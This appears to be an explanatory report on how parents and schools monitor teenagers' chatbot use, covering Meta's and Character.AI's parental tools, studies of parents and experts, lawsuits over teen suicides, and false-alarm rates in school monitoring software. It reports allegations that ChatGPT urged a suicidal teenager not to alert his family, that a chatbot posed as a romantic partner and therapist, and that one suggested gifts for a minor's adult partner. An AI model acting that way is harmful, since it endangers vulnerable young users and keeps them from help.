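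Meta shows the topic even if the chatbot refused to answer, so a question about an eating disorder would probably appear as Health and Well-being, as would a question about stretching before a run. Suppose that, of 1,000 teenagers who use Meta AI in a week, 20 ask about a serious health problem and another 380 ask about colds, acne or fitness. The parents of all 400 would see Health and Well-being. A parent who sees it should raise their estimate that something is seriously wrong from 2% to 5%, so if all 400 sets of parents became alarmed, most would be worrying needlessly.

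An empty list isn't very reassuring either. The message "No topics available yet" can appear when the teenager's messages were too short or vague to classify. Topics also disappear after a week, so a parent who checks once a month sees the topics from only about a quarter of the teenager's use.

The teenager can see the same list, and Meta suggests that parents look at it with their child, which may make checking it feel less like spying. Meta also offers parents 11 questions to ask, developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center. One is whether the teenager has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a person. Only one of the 11 refers to the topic list, so a parent could ask the other ten without linking an account.

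### Character.AI's weekly email

Character.AI introduced Parental Insights in March 2025, after parents sued the company over harm to their children. A weekly email gave the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they used most and the time spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). The email contained no chat logs, as Waters (2025) reported in *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*.

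The teenager had to turn the feature on by entering a parent's email address in the account preferences. Futurism wrote that it seemed "absurdly easy for teens to bypass". A teenager who didn't want a parent to get the email could leave the feature off.

For the families who did use it, the email showed attachment better than a topic list did. A father who learned that his daughter had spent 11 hours in a week with one character would have good reason to ask her about it, even without knowing what she had said. Meta's list might show him only the topic "Entertainment", which includes fictional worlds.

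In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, eight months after it launched the weekly email. It first limited their chats to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit before the deadline, according to Fortune (2025). According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters, and parents could still get reports.

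Closing the chats protected children whose parents had never heard of Parental Insights. But the closure depends on identifying who is under 18, so the company introduced a new age-checking system. A teenager the system misclassifies as an adult can keep chatting, and no parent would receive a report, because Parental Insights was for users under 18.

Meta also paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version, and promised that parental controls would apply to that version, according to its *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). The topic list therefore covers conversations with Meta's general assistant, while teenagers cannot use the AI characters, whose chats are the most likely to resemble a friendship or romance.

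Character.AI's reports later seem to have become less informative. ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool* quotes the company's Safety Center as still offering parents a weekly report on time spent and top characters in July 2026. A teenager needed the parent's confirmation to stop sharing. An undated FAQ from k-ID, an age-verification company, describes what appears to be a newer version that shows parents only how much time the teenager spends in the app and when. The invited person must prove they are an adult, which would rule out a classmate but not a 19-year-old cousin. The teenager can disconnect at any time, though the adult is notified. Parents can't use the connection to set a time limit.

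Other large companies seem to give parents information about chats less regularly. OpenAI says ChatGPT's parental controls don't let parents read or monitor conversations, but it sends alerts in limited situations. Driscoll and colleagues write that parents can set and monitor content and time limits in Amazon's Alexa+ Kids, but they don't mention a summary of what a child has said.

### One conversation in four forms

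An invented example shows how much each kind of report leaves out. At 9:50 on a Tuesday evening, Nora, who is 14, asks a chatbot for help with a biology worksheet. Half an hour later she mentions that she ate lunch in the library again because her friends have stopped saving her a seat. She says one of them is being horrible only because that friend's parents are divorcing, which is a secret. She also says the chatbot is easier to talk to than any of them. Then she asks for a believable excuse to stay home on Friday. The chatbot helps her write a message to her mother about a stomach ache, and she logs off at 10:30.

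| What Nora's mother gets | What she can infer | What she can't tell | What Nora gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Nora is lonely and plans to fake an illness on Friday | Whether Nora was exaggerating, or what she has told other people | Everything she wrote, including her friend's secret |
| Written summary: "Nora got help with biology and discussed a problem with friends" | Something is wrong between Nora and her friends | How serious it is, and what Nora plans for Friday | The fact that she has fallen out with them |
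| Topic labels: Academics, Relationships | Nora used the chatbot for schoolwork and something personal | Whether it concerned a friend, a boyfriend or a relative | A hint that something personal is on her mind |
| Usage figure: 40 minutes, ending at 10:30 | Nora was up late with the chatbot | What they discussed | Her bedtime habits |

Only the transcript would warn Nora's mother about Friday, and only if she reads it in time. If Nora sends 30 messages of 15 words each in an evening and gets 30 replies of 120 words each, that is about 4,000 words, or 20,000 over five evenings. At 240 words a minute, her mother would need almost an hour and a half a week to read it all, and most of it would be about biology.

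Transcripts also expose people who have no say in the matter. Nora's friend never agreed to let Nora's mother learn about her parents' divorce. A summary can leave out the divorce and still convey that Nora is unhappy.

Usage figures are more useful than the table suggests. If Nora's time with the chatbot grows from 40 minutes an evening to three hours over two months, the figures show the increase, while the topic list still shows Academics and Relationships. Usage figures are also the least intrusive report, and they may be the best one for a parent who mainly wants to know whether a child is relying on a chatbot too much. However, they don't show the reason for an increase, which could be a large history project.

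### What parents say they want

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed parents about invented exchanges between children and a chatbot. They generated the exchanges with a language model, removed near-duplicates, and had four parents rate the remaining 66. They kept 12 that seemed realistic and that the four parents disagreed about. In 45-minute interviews, 24 other parents then read as many of the 12 as they had time for.

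The most common worry, mentioned by twenty parents, was that a child might have harmful intentions, for example when asking how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. The chatbot had refused to help, but many parents reacted more strongly to the question than to the reply. Thirteen parents thought a reply had missed what the child really meant. When a child asked how to get only perfect scores, one parent wanted the chatbot to ask what the child was struggling with. Five worried about children becoming too dependent on the chatbot.

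Meta's topic list would not help much with most of these worries. The question about the fire has no obvious place among the 16 topics. Another child in the study asked for a really mean joke to use on someone at school, which Meta might file under Entertainment because that topic includes humor. A third child told the chatbot "I love you", which may be too short to classify. The parents wanted to know why a child had asked something, which they couldn't learn from a topic label.

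Their preferences for reports were clear, although parents could name more than one:

| What parents wanted | Parents, of 24 |
|---|---|
| An alert when something looked worrying | 20 |
| The full transcript afterward | 13 |
| A summary afterward | 8 |
| To be there during use | 1 |
| To check in during use | 1 |

Parents of younger children were more likely to want transcripts. Each parent tended to want the same kinds of information whatever the exchange was about. Some parents did want something like Meta's list. After reading the exchange in which the child professed love, one parent asked for a weekly summary of keyword topics and saw no need for an immediate message.

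These wishes do not show that any of the reports would protect a child. The parents had just read exchanges that the researchers had chosen partly because they were likely to raise concern. Everyday behavior can be quite different. Of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot, ten had not monitored that use. The mothers in Philadelphia liked the V-chip too, although it made little difference. Driscoll and colleagues did not ask children how they would respond to the reports.

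Each exchange in the study was one question and one reply, so parents could read it in full within a minute or two. Parents have more reason to use a summary when a conversation runs for weeks, but the summary is also more likely to be inaccurate.

### How a written summary can mislead

A good summary could tell Nora's mother in one sentence that Nora feels left out and plans to miss school on Friday. But most of Nora's messages are about biology, so a language model that gives each subject space in proportion to how much of the conversation it takes up could easily omit her plan to miss school.

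A summary can also mention the right subject with the wrong emphasis. "Nora discussed a disagreement with friends and received advice" is accurate, but it makes the problem sound under control. A summary can just as easily exaggerate a concern. If a boy asks for help with a crime story, his parents might receive a note about his interest in violence.

Problems that build up slowly are even harder to spot in a summary. Suppose Nora sends 50 messages a week for eight weeks and mentions eating lunch alone once each week. If the summary covers only subjects that take up at least 5% of her messages, it leaves out her lunches, which account for only 2%. Summarizing all eight weeks together would not help, because the share would still be 2%. The software would need to detect remarks that recur, even if each one is brief.

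A guardian who has only the summary can't spot any of these errors. Checking it against the transcript would take time and intrude on the child's privacy, which the summary was meant to avoid.

No one appears to have published a test of whether AI-written summaries of children's chats are accurate, or of whether topic lists and weekly reports make children safer. Meta wrote in its April announcement that its supervision tools were "proving helpful to families", but the only figure it gave was growth in enrollment. More parents may be looking at the lists without learning anything that helps their children.

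The closest research concerns university teachers. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (Ma, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one AI tutors programming students and another summarizes each session for the instructor and flags possible risks, such as a student copying answers. Six instructors tried it for about half an hour with data from 230 real sessions. They rated its usefulness 4.5 out of 5 on average, and all six agreed that it was trustworthy.

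The questionnaire measured how much the instructors trusted the summaries, not whether the summaries were accurate. A wrong summary can do more harm when readers trust it, because a parent who reads that all is well has less reason to ask their child. The instructors also knew their subject well enough to judge whether an account of a programming session made sense. Few parents are as well equipped to judge whether an account of a teenager's mood is plausible.

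Testing the summaries' accuracy would be fairly easy and wouldn't require reading a real child's chats. A company could write several hundred invented conversations, hide in each one something a parent would want to know, either in a single remark or spread over weeks, and count how many summaries mentioned it. It could also include harmless conversations to measure how often the summaries raised a false alarm. The company could then show the summaries to parents and ask what they would do next, because Nora's mother might read about her stomach ache and still just write a note to the school.

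## What parents notice in their children's chats, and what experts notice

A full transcript helps only parents who can tell which parts of it matter. Researchers have begun to compare how parents and professionals read young people's chats. The two groups notice different things, but nobody has yet shown which group is right more often.

### Single events and repeated signs

In the summer of 2025, Yu and colleagues interviewed eight American parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*. Eleven young people aged 13 to 21 had donated 253 of their conversations with characters on Character.AI. The researchers chose eight excerpts and asked most participants to comment on four of them. In one, a lonely teenager told a fictional president about being bullied. In another, a video game character comforted a teenager after a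 bad breakup.

Parents tended to react to single events, and often rated a whole conversation as high risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange. Experts wanted to know how often a subject came up and whether things were getting worse. One expert would respond to a passing mention of self-harm with a hotline number, and would tell the parents if the mentions became a pattern. Another worried less about what a teenager said to a character than about the teenager spending several hours a day chatting with it at the expense of school, family and hobbies.

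Parents and experts also objected to different things in the romantic excerpts. One mother thought a scene looked like a one-night stand, and another saw a kind of cheating that undercut what she had taught her children about commitment. Experts more often asked what the teenager was learning. One pointed out that a character that always has the perfect answer gives a teenager no practice at working through a conflict with a partner.

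These are tendencies, and some participants didn't fit them. One expert thought that any mention of suicide called for a report, as it would in a counseling session. On romantic chats, seven experts and five parents would accept them under some conditions, while two experts and four parents would not accept them for any minor. (That makes nine parents in a study of eight, so at least one probably appears in both counts.)

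Both ways of judging have a drawback, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 teenagers are in danger. In one month, 18 of the 20 mention self-harm to a chatbot at least once, and 12 mention it at least three times. Of the other 980, 98 mention it at least once, perhaps because of a song or a novel for school, and 10 mention it at least three times.

| When parents get an alert | Teenagers in danger | Teenagers not in danger | Precision | Teenagers in danger missed |
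|---|---|---|---|---|
| After any mention | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 |
| After three mentions | 12 | 10 | 55% | 8 |

Waiting for a pattern spares 88 families a false alarm, but it misses six more teenagers in danger and reaches the others later. A mother with one child to think about may reasonably prefer not to wait, while a counselor who has seen false alarms damage teenagers' trust may prefer waiting.

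The interventions that parents and experts wanted differed in the same way. Besides crises, parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, and one wanted to be notified of even the most minor conversation. Most experts would involve parents only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. Otherwise they would have the chatbot suggest a hotline, a professional or a trusted adult. One expert doubted that any teenager would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents. Participants also proposed a neutral "lobby" character that would check on a teenager after an intense chat without telling anyone else.

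Both groups wanted alerts to explain what had happened and to suggest how to talk about it, instead of pasting in the raw conversation.

The study is weak evidence for general claims about parents or experts. Four of the 13 experts completed only part of it, and all the participants were American. The excerpts were also a poor test of how well people notice patterns, because a short excerpt can't show whether a subject keeps coming up. The researchers offered links to the full conversations, but some took up to 40 minutes to read. Much of what the experts said therefore describes what they would look for rather than what they found.

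Expertise may not explain all of the difference between the parents and the experts, since ten of the 13 experts had no children and six were in their twenties. However, two were mothers of teenagers, and both argued against close monitoring by parents. The study did not measure whether each young person was actually in trouble, so it doesn't show whose judgment was better.

### What parents and teenagers post about

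Those parents read excerpts that researchers had chosen for them. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) examined what parents write about unprompted. They collected 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to July 2026 from six parenting forums and two teenager forums on Reddit. They removed unusable posts and searched the rest for words such as "chatbot" and the names of apps, which left 10,780. A language model then picked out the posts about AI companions, or about using any AI for company, emotional support or role-play. It found 1,489 in the teenager forums but only 139 in the parenting forums.

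The researchers drew up 20 categories covering uses, risks, benefits and parents' strategies. A post could fall into several or none. A second language model, GPT-5.4, sorted all 1,628 posts. Two people also sorted the same 100 posts independently, and the researchers checked the model against the answers on which the two agreed.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Seven categories were too rare to assess. For the others, kappa ranged from 0.48 to 0.94 between the two people, and from 0.57 to 0.89 between the model and the agreed answers. The table gives the results most relevant to what parents notice.

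| What the post mentions | Teenager forums | Parenting forums | Model's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% | 0.76 |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% | 0.87 |
| Sexual or other age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% | 0.85 |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% | 0.84 |

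Parents raised sexual content as a risk about seven times as often as teenagers did, while teenagers most often raised their own dependence. This fits the interviews that Yu and colleagues held in 2024, in which teenagers worried about becoming addicted to virtual relationships and parents worried about misinformation, data collection and inappropriate content. On Reddit, teenagers often wrote about loneliness, but parents hardly mentioned it when describing their children.

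Berkane and colleagues attribute the gaps to what a person outside the conversation can see. Some use leaves signs outside the chat, such as a light under the bedroom door at two in the morning. Explicit messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a log. A boy who vents about a fight with a friend leaves no such signs, and his messages look like any other conversation. His parents are therefore unlikely to notice that he has started to rely on a chatbot for comfort.

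Some other results support this explanation. Parents mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about as often as teenagers did (22% of posts against 20%), but mentioned companion apps about half as often (24% against 49%). Parents may know ChatGPT from their own use and learn of a companion app only when they find it on a child's phone. The strategies parents described also relied mostly on what they could observe from outside. Limiting or blocking use appeared in 39% of their posts, monitoring in 37%, talking with the child in 32%, and using the chatbot together in 3%.

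### Not seeing and not posting

The parents' percentages come from only 139 posts, so chance could move any of them by up to about eight points either way. The gaps on sexual content as a risk (40 points) and emotional support as a benefit (22 points) are far too large to be due to chance. The gap on using AI for emotional support could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points. The three-point gap on dependence could easily be due to chance.

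A bigger problem is that parents choose whether to post, and they often do so because something has alarmed them. A father who finds sexual messages on his son's phone may well ask strangers what to do. If he finds that his son has asked a chatbot how to make up with a friend, he has no reason to post. He has seen the emotional support, but the data would look the same as if he had missed it. The parents were also writing about children of any age, many of them much younger than the users of a forum for teenagers.

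Comparing the percentages of all posts that mention dependence may understate how much parents overlook it relative to teenagers. Only 31% of the teenagers' posts mentioned any risk, compared with 69% of the parents', perhaps partly because the filter kept any post that named a companion app, including complaints that the app was down. Among the posts that did mention a risk, dependence came up in about 61% of the teenagers' posts but only 23% of the parents'.

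Surveys are better evidence than Reddit posts that parents don't see the emotional support their children get from chatbots, because surveys don't depend on who decides to post. In a survey by McBain and colleagues, most of the young people who said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. The Reddit posts give some detail on what parents find instead.

### How practitioners judge a chatbot's replies

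The chatbot's answers can also be a problem. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, many of them social workers, therapists or psychologists. The researchers used an AI tool to generate 100 scenarios based on documented cases of harm to children, each with a message from a young person at risk. They chose 12 of the messages and collected real chatbot replies to each. Every practitioner read two or three of the messages and compared two replies to each.

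In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. One chatbot suggested gifts and ignored the ages. Its reply appalled the practitioners, but a filter for forbidden content would not have caught anything in it.

Practitioners also objected to replies that many parents might find reassuring. Several thought a chatbot could do harm by refusing to discuss a dangerous subject. One explained that if a student who has always felt alone finally asks for help and doesn't get it, the student may conclude that there is no point in asking. Even correct advice could fail because of its wording. A girl who doesn't think of her relationship as violent may ignore a hotline with "sexual assault" in its name. A child who reads that school staff must report abuse may decide to say nothing at school.

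The practitioners sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one thought the advice could be very dangerous and another approved of it. One practitioner would not name a right answer to a message about an absent parent without knowing more, including whether the mother was sitting nearby.

Each chat consisted of one invented message and one reply, so the study shows little about how practitioners would judge a conversation that lasted months. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and newer chatbots may reply differently. Cha and colleagues did not show the replies to parents, so it is unknown how many parents would have raised the same objections.

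### What the Setzer and Raine families could see

Lawsuits over two teenagers' deaths describe conversations that did last for months. The accounts below are the parents' allegations against the companies they sued.

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. According to The Independent, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he was noticeably withdrawn by May, quit his school's junior varsity basketball team and fell asleep in class. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that his grades dropped, that he shut himself in his room, and that his family found him a tutor and a therapist. In November the therapist, who did not know he was using Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and recommended that he spend less time on social media.

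His parents also took away his phone. WKMG's *Orlando mom says chatbot caused 14-year-old son to kill himself* (2024) reports the allegation that he then looked for other ways to reach the app. He died in February 2024. Central Florida Public Media's *Orlando mother sues over AI platform's role in boy's death by suicide* (2024) reports the complaint's claim that his family had not known he depended on the chatbot.

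Megan Garcia recalled in an interview quoted by Fortune that she had asked her son whom he was talking to on his phone, and felt relieved when he told her it was "just an AI bot". In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot had presented itself as a romantic partner and a psychotherapist, and that the service had no way to notify an adult. She also said she still had not been allowed to see her son's last messages, because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

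By this account, Setzer's parents noticed a great deal and acted on it, but they could not explain what they saw. Neither could his therapist, who had clinical training but had not seen the chats.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and other schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The *First Amended Complaint* puts his use at a few dozen chats a day in January and more than 300 a day by April.

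Berkane and colleagues expect parents to notice such heavy use, but teenagers who do their homework with ChatGPT can spend hours on it and appear to be studying. The complaint also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign at home so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline throughout, which would mean the company had evidence of a pattern that no one at home could see.

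In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The warning signs in these accounts look clearer in hindsight than they would have at the time. Many teenagers who aren't in danger also quit a team, sleep badly and shut their bedroom doors, but their parents have no reason to sue, so their cases don't reach court. Two deaths therefore can't show how often these signs mean a teenager is in danger.

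### What only a guardian knows

A guardian usually knows what a child has been through, what is happening at home and how the child normally behaves. Both the parents and the experts Yu and colleagues interviewed thought a young person's maturity, past trauma and mental health affected how risky a conversation was. A chatbot can ask about these things, as the practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study recommended, but a frightened child may not answer truthfully.

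Suppose a girl types that she can't do this anymore. Her father may know that she says so before every exam, or that her grandmother died in March and she has just given up swimming, which she used to love.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could help. Suppose 1,000 teenagers send such a message and 50 of them are in danger. Suppose also that 30 of those 50 have recently given up a favorite activity, as have 95 of the other 950. A company that sees only the message can estimate the chance of danger at 5%. A parent who learns of the message and knows their child has given up swimming can estimate it at 24% (30 of 125). For a teenager who has not given up a favorite activity, the chance is about 2% (20 of 875).

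The same knowledge can mislead parents. Of the 50 teenagers in danger, 20 have given up nothing, which might reassure their parents. Children may also hide how they feel at home, and one practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study observed that young people who are being harmed often play down the harm to protect themselves.

Advising a child to tell a guardian about a problem, or sending the guardian an alert, can be risky when the guardian is part of the danger. A chatbot might advise a hungry child to tell a parent, but one practitioner warned that this could go very badly if the parent's addiction is the reason there is no food. Another warned that telling parents about a teenage pregnancy could be life-threatening in some communities.

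### Whether guidance would help

None of these studies tested whether training or written guidance makes parents better at reading a chat. Berkane and colleagues recommend that parents talk with their children about how they use chatbots, and the participants Yu and colleagues interviewed asked for advice with each alert, but neither study tested these ideas. The randomized trials of digital safety courses mostly measured screen time and bullying. Deciding what to teach would also be hard, because anyone designing a course to train parents to agree with experts would first have to choose which experts to follow.

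Some of what parents lack, however, has little to do with clinical skill. Garcia asked a good question and was truthfully told that her son was talking to a bot. She might have been less relieved if she had known that a chatbot could play a lover or a therapist. A company could explain that to parents in a sentence. Learning to tell a passing dark remark from one that is part of a worsening pattern probably takes much longer, and most parents will never see enough cases to learn it.

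An alert could make up for part of that inexperience. One expert in Yu and colleagues' study suggested that alerts include how often a behavior had recurred. For example, an alert that a boy had mentioned self-harm on four days that month would show his mother a pattern she might have missed even if she had read the transcript.

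## School monitoring software and the problem of too many alerts

American schools were sending alerts about children's writing long before chatbot companies did. Most of these alerts go to a counselor or principal, who decides whether to call the parents. Families don't have to switch anything on, because the district buys the software and it covers every student with a school account or laptop. In *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, 89% of teachers said their school used such software. Schools have largely avoided the low uptake that limits Instagram's supervision tools, so their records are more useful for studying the later steps, when an adult has to act on an alert.

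### Who reads a flag and who gets the call

Gaggle monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. Its software scans school email, documents and chats around the clock, even when a student logs in on a personal device. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) described what happens when the software flags something. An employee reads the passage and the text around it. If the content looks worrying, a second employee decides how urgent it is. Gaggle emails the district's chosen contacts about less urgent cases and phones them if a child may be in immediate danger. If nobody responds after three attempts and a life seems to be at risk, Gaggle asks the police to check on the child.

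In the 2020–21 school year, Gaggle sent 340,306 emails and made 20,085 emergency calls, 8,715 of them about suicide or self-harm. The company told the senators it believed the calls had saved at least 1,400 lives, but didn't explain how it arrived at that number.

GoGuardian Beacon monitors searches, websites, email and documents. According to a GoGuardian product overview, only the Beacon 24/7 tier includes a trained specialist who reviews alerts about suicide plans and phones the school. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that 71% of the companies studied used AI to flag students' activity, but only 43% had people to review the flags.

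These products now cover chatbots too. In summer 2025 Beacon began scanning students' conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Talkie-AI, according to GoGuardian (2025). A year later it covered dozens of AI sites, and GoGuardian (2026) announced that administrators would soon be able to read the student's prompts and the chatbot's replies. Gaggle also offers a tool that monitors chats with Gemini and ChatGPT. Education Week (2026) reports that Gemini is available to students of all ages. Children under 13 can't have a ChatGPT account to link to a parent's, so schools may be the only ones to get an alert about a younger child.

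In *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), Securly, another monitoring company, reports flagging 47,429 prompts for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, about one for every four students who used AI. Securly puts this at 2% of prompts, but it seems to have divided by the number of conversations, and a conversation usually contains more than one prompt. It doesn't report how many of the flagged students were in danger.

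### How many alerts were non-issues

Monitoring companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from school districts. Lurye (2025) analyzed records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press article *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle's monitoring software had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of these alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, administrators questioned one student who had written "gonna die" about running a fitness test in Crocs.

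Gaggle says its employees screen alerts before a school sees them, so human review had not removed most of the false alarms. The other third of the alerts were not necessarily emergencies either, since Gaggle also looks for drugs, nudity and harassment.

Such records can be hard to get. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the Lawrence district to pay more than $113,000 of students' legal fees because it had violated the state's open records law.

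*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, found that Gaggle had sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in Vancouver, Washington, in a year, or 10% of the district's students. Many alerts were serious, but others concerned an essay about consent or a silly chat between friends. A school counselor said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases, and that families often hadn't known anything was wrong. The district also mistakenly released almost 3,500 student documents to reporters with the names still on them.

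Software without reviewers can produce far more alerts. According to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*, the 400-student district of New Franklin, Missouri, uses the free version of a product called Bark and has had hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, which works out to at least 500 per student.

### Why a good detector still gives mostly false alarms

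Suppose that 20 of a district's 10,000 students are in acute danger in a given month. The software flags 90% of those 20 students and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All of these numbers are invented.)

The software then flags 18 students in danger and about 100 who are not. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern a student in danger, is 18 out of 118, or 15%. The general formula is:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

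Here *p* is the share of students in danger (0.002), *d* is the detection rate (0.9) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (0.01). Because *p* is so small, reducing false alarms helps precision much more than catching more of the students in danger. Perfect detection would raise precision only to 17%, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 26%.

Among 10,000 students, a false-alarm rate of 1% a month produces about 1,000 false alarms over a ten-month school year, or one for every ten students.

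Most detectors calculate a score and send an alert if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more students in danger. The table shows the trade-off for this detector, assuming that the scores of students in danger and those of other students each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have equal width.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Students in danger missed | False alarms | Precision |
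|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 70% | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 58% |
| High | 81% | 0.3% | 4 | 30 | 35% |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| Low | 96% | 3% | 1 | 299 | 6% |

Each additional student in danger takes more false alarms to find than the last. Lowering the threshold from very high to high finds two more students but adds 20 false alarms. Lowering it from the original setting to the lowest finds only one more student and adds 199 false alarms.

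Human reviewers can improve precision without changing the threshold. If they dismissed 80 of the original 100 false alarms and, by mistake, one of the 18 real cases, precision would rise from 15% to 46%. They would still miss the two students the software never flagged.

An alert with 15% precision is still important to a parent. It raises the estimated chance that the child is in acute danger from 0.2% to 15%, which is reason enough to check on the child at once, even though the child will usually be safe.

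### What repeated false alarms do to the people who get them

Hospitals have studied this problem under the name alarm fatigue. In a 2015 study at an American children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work and found that 99% of the patient monitor alarms on an ordinary ward required no action, as did 87% in intensive care. Nurses responded more slowly the more of these alarms they had been exposed to in the previous two hours. Busy shifts may explain part of the delay.

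In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern among clinicians who received reminders from an electronic records system. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them about 30% less likely to accept one.

A randomized trial by Colin Walsh and colleagues, covered in AJMC (2025), tested alerts about suicide risk. Doctors decided to screen the patient 42% of the time when an alert interrupted their work, compared with 4% when the warning only appeared in the patient's chart. Interruptions clearly help, but they also make frequent alerts tiring, and even when interrupted, the doctors did not screen most of the patients.

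There is less evidence from schools. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against surveillance, quotes one administrator as saying of Bark's self-harm alerts that "they were all false positives". In New Franklin, staff give priority to students who set off alerts often. This makes the number of alerts manageable, but a student whose first alert is serious may have to wait.

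Parents are unlikely to suffer alarm fatigue in the same way, since each has only a few children and ChatGPT's alerts are meant to be rare. But even one false alarm could make a parent take the next alert less seriously.

### Whether the alerts save lives

Some alerts have reached an adult in time. Tracy Clements, a counselor in Neosho, Missouri, thought monitoring software was a toy until it alerted her to a student's search about a lethal dose of medicine. She couldn't reach the parents, so she drove to the house, where she saw pills and a glass of water on the kitchen table, and arranged help. In Keene, Texas, according to Gaggle's letter, a principal got an alert about a girl on a Friday evening when the student records system was down. He raced to the school to find a paper copy of her parents' number, and the girl's mother reached her just before she could take an overdose.

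NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes the New York Times' account of another case, in which a girl's text to a friend reached her school's head counselor, who contacted the police. Her family had been asleep, and she had already taken pills when her mother and a police officer got to her.

Neither mother needed clinical training to help, but each needed to be told that her daughter was in danger and to be close enough to reach her. This is the best case for alerting guardians, but it also depended on school staff who answered the phone at night and, in Neosho, on a counselor who could go when the parents couldn't be reached.

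Companies and schools have good reason to publicize successes like these, but such cases don't show how often alerts work. In 2023 RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the research and found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. School staff told RAND's researchers that the software had identified students they hadn't known were at risk. But as the researchers wrote in Time, no study had followed flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or counted the at-risk students the software missed.

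Even published research has used alerts as a substitute for outcomes. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied 227 young people with severe alerts from Bark and used the alert itself as the measure of suicide-related behavior. GoGuardian goes further in its advertising, saying that Beacon has prevented 18,623 students from coming to physical harm. A footnote to its 2025 announcement shows that this is the number of at-risk students about whom it notified schools. If only 15% of them had been in danger, as in the example above, the number would be about 2,800 students, and some of those would have been safe without an alert.

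The strongest evidence in Beacon's favor is a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares 65 counties where schools kept using Beacon with 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the rates were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. A gap remained after adjustment for demographic and regional differences.

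That would be an enormous benefit, but the preprint states that it can't firmly establish a cause. Districts that buy Beacon may also hire counselors or start other prevention programs. Neosho averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon and had none in the following four years, but it had also built a community-wide mental health program, and Clements doesn't give the software full credit. A GoGuardian blog post (2025) describes the county analysis with the words "We analyzed", which suggests that the company was involved in the research. A trial that introduced the software in randomly chosen districts first would be much more convincing.

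### Discipline, police and self-censorship

Schools often use alerts to discipline students as well as to get them help. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had flagged students for discipline, and 59% said students had been punished as a result (LA School Report). Fewer teachers, 54%, said it had been used to connect students with a counselor, therapist or social worker (Education Week, 2022). Among students, 55% of Hispanic and 48% of Black respondents said monitoring had got them or a schoolmate into trouble, compared with 41% of white respondents (K-12 Dive).

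In the same survey, 44% of teachers at monitored schools said the monitoring had led the police to contact students. RAND researchers found that some schools send suicide alerts straight to the police on weekends and holidays, when no staff are available to read them. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. Some of these hospitalizations may have saved lives, but the figures don't show how many.

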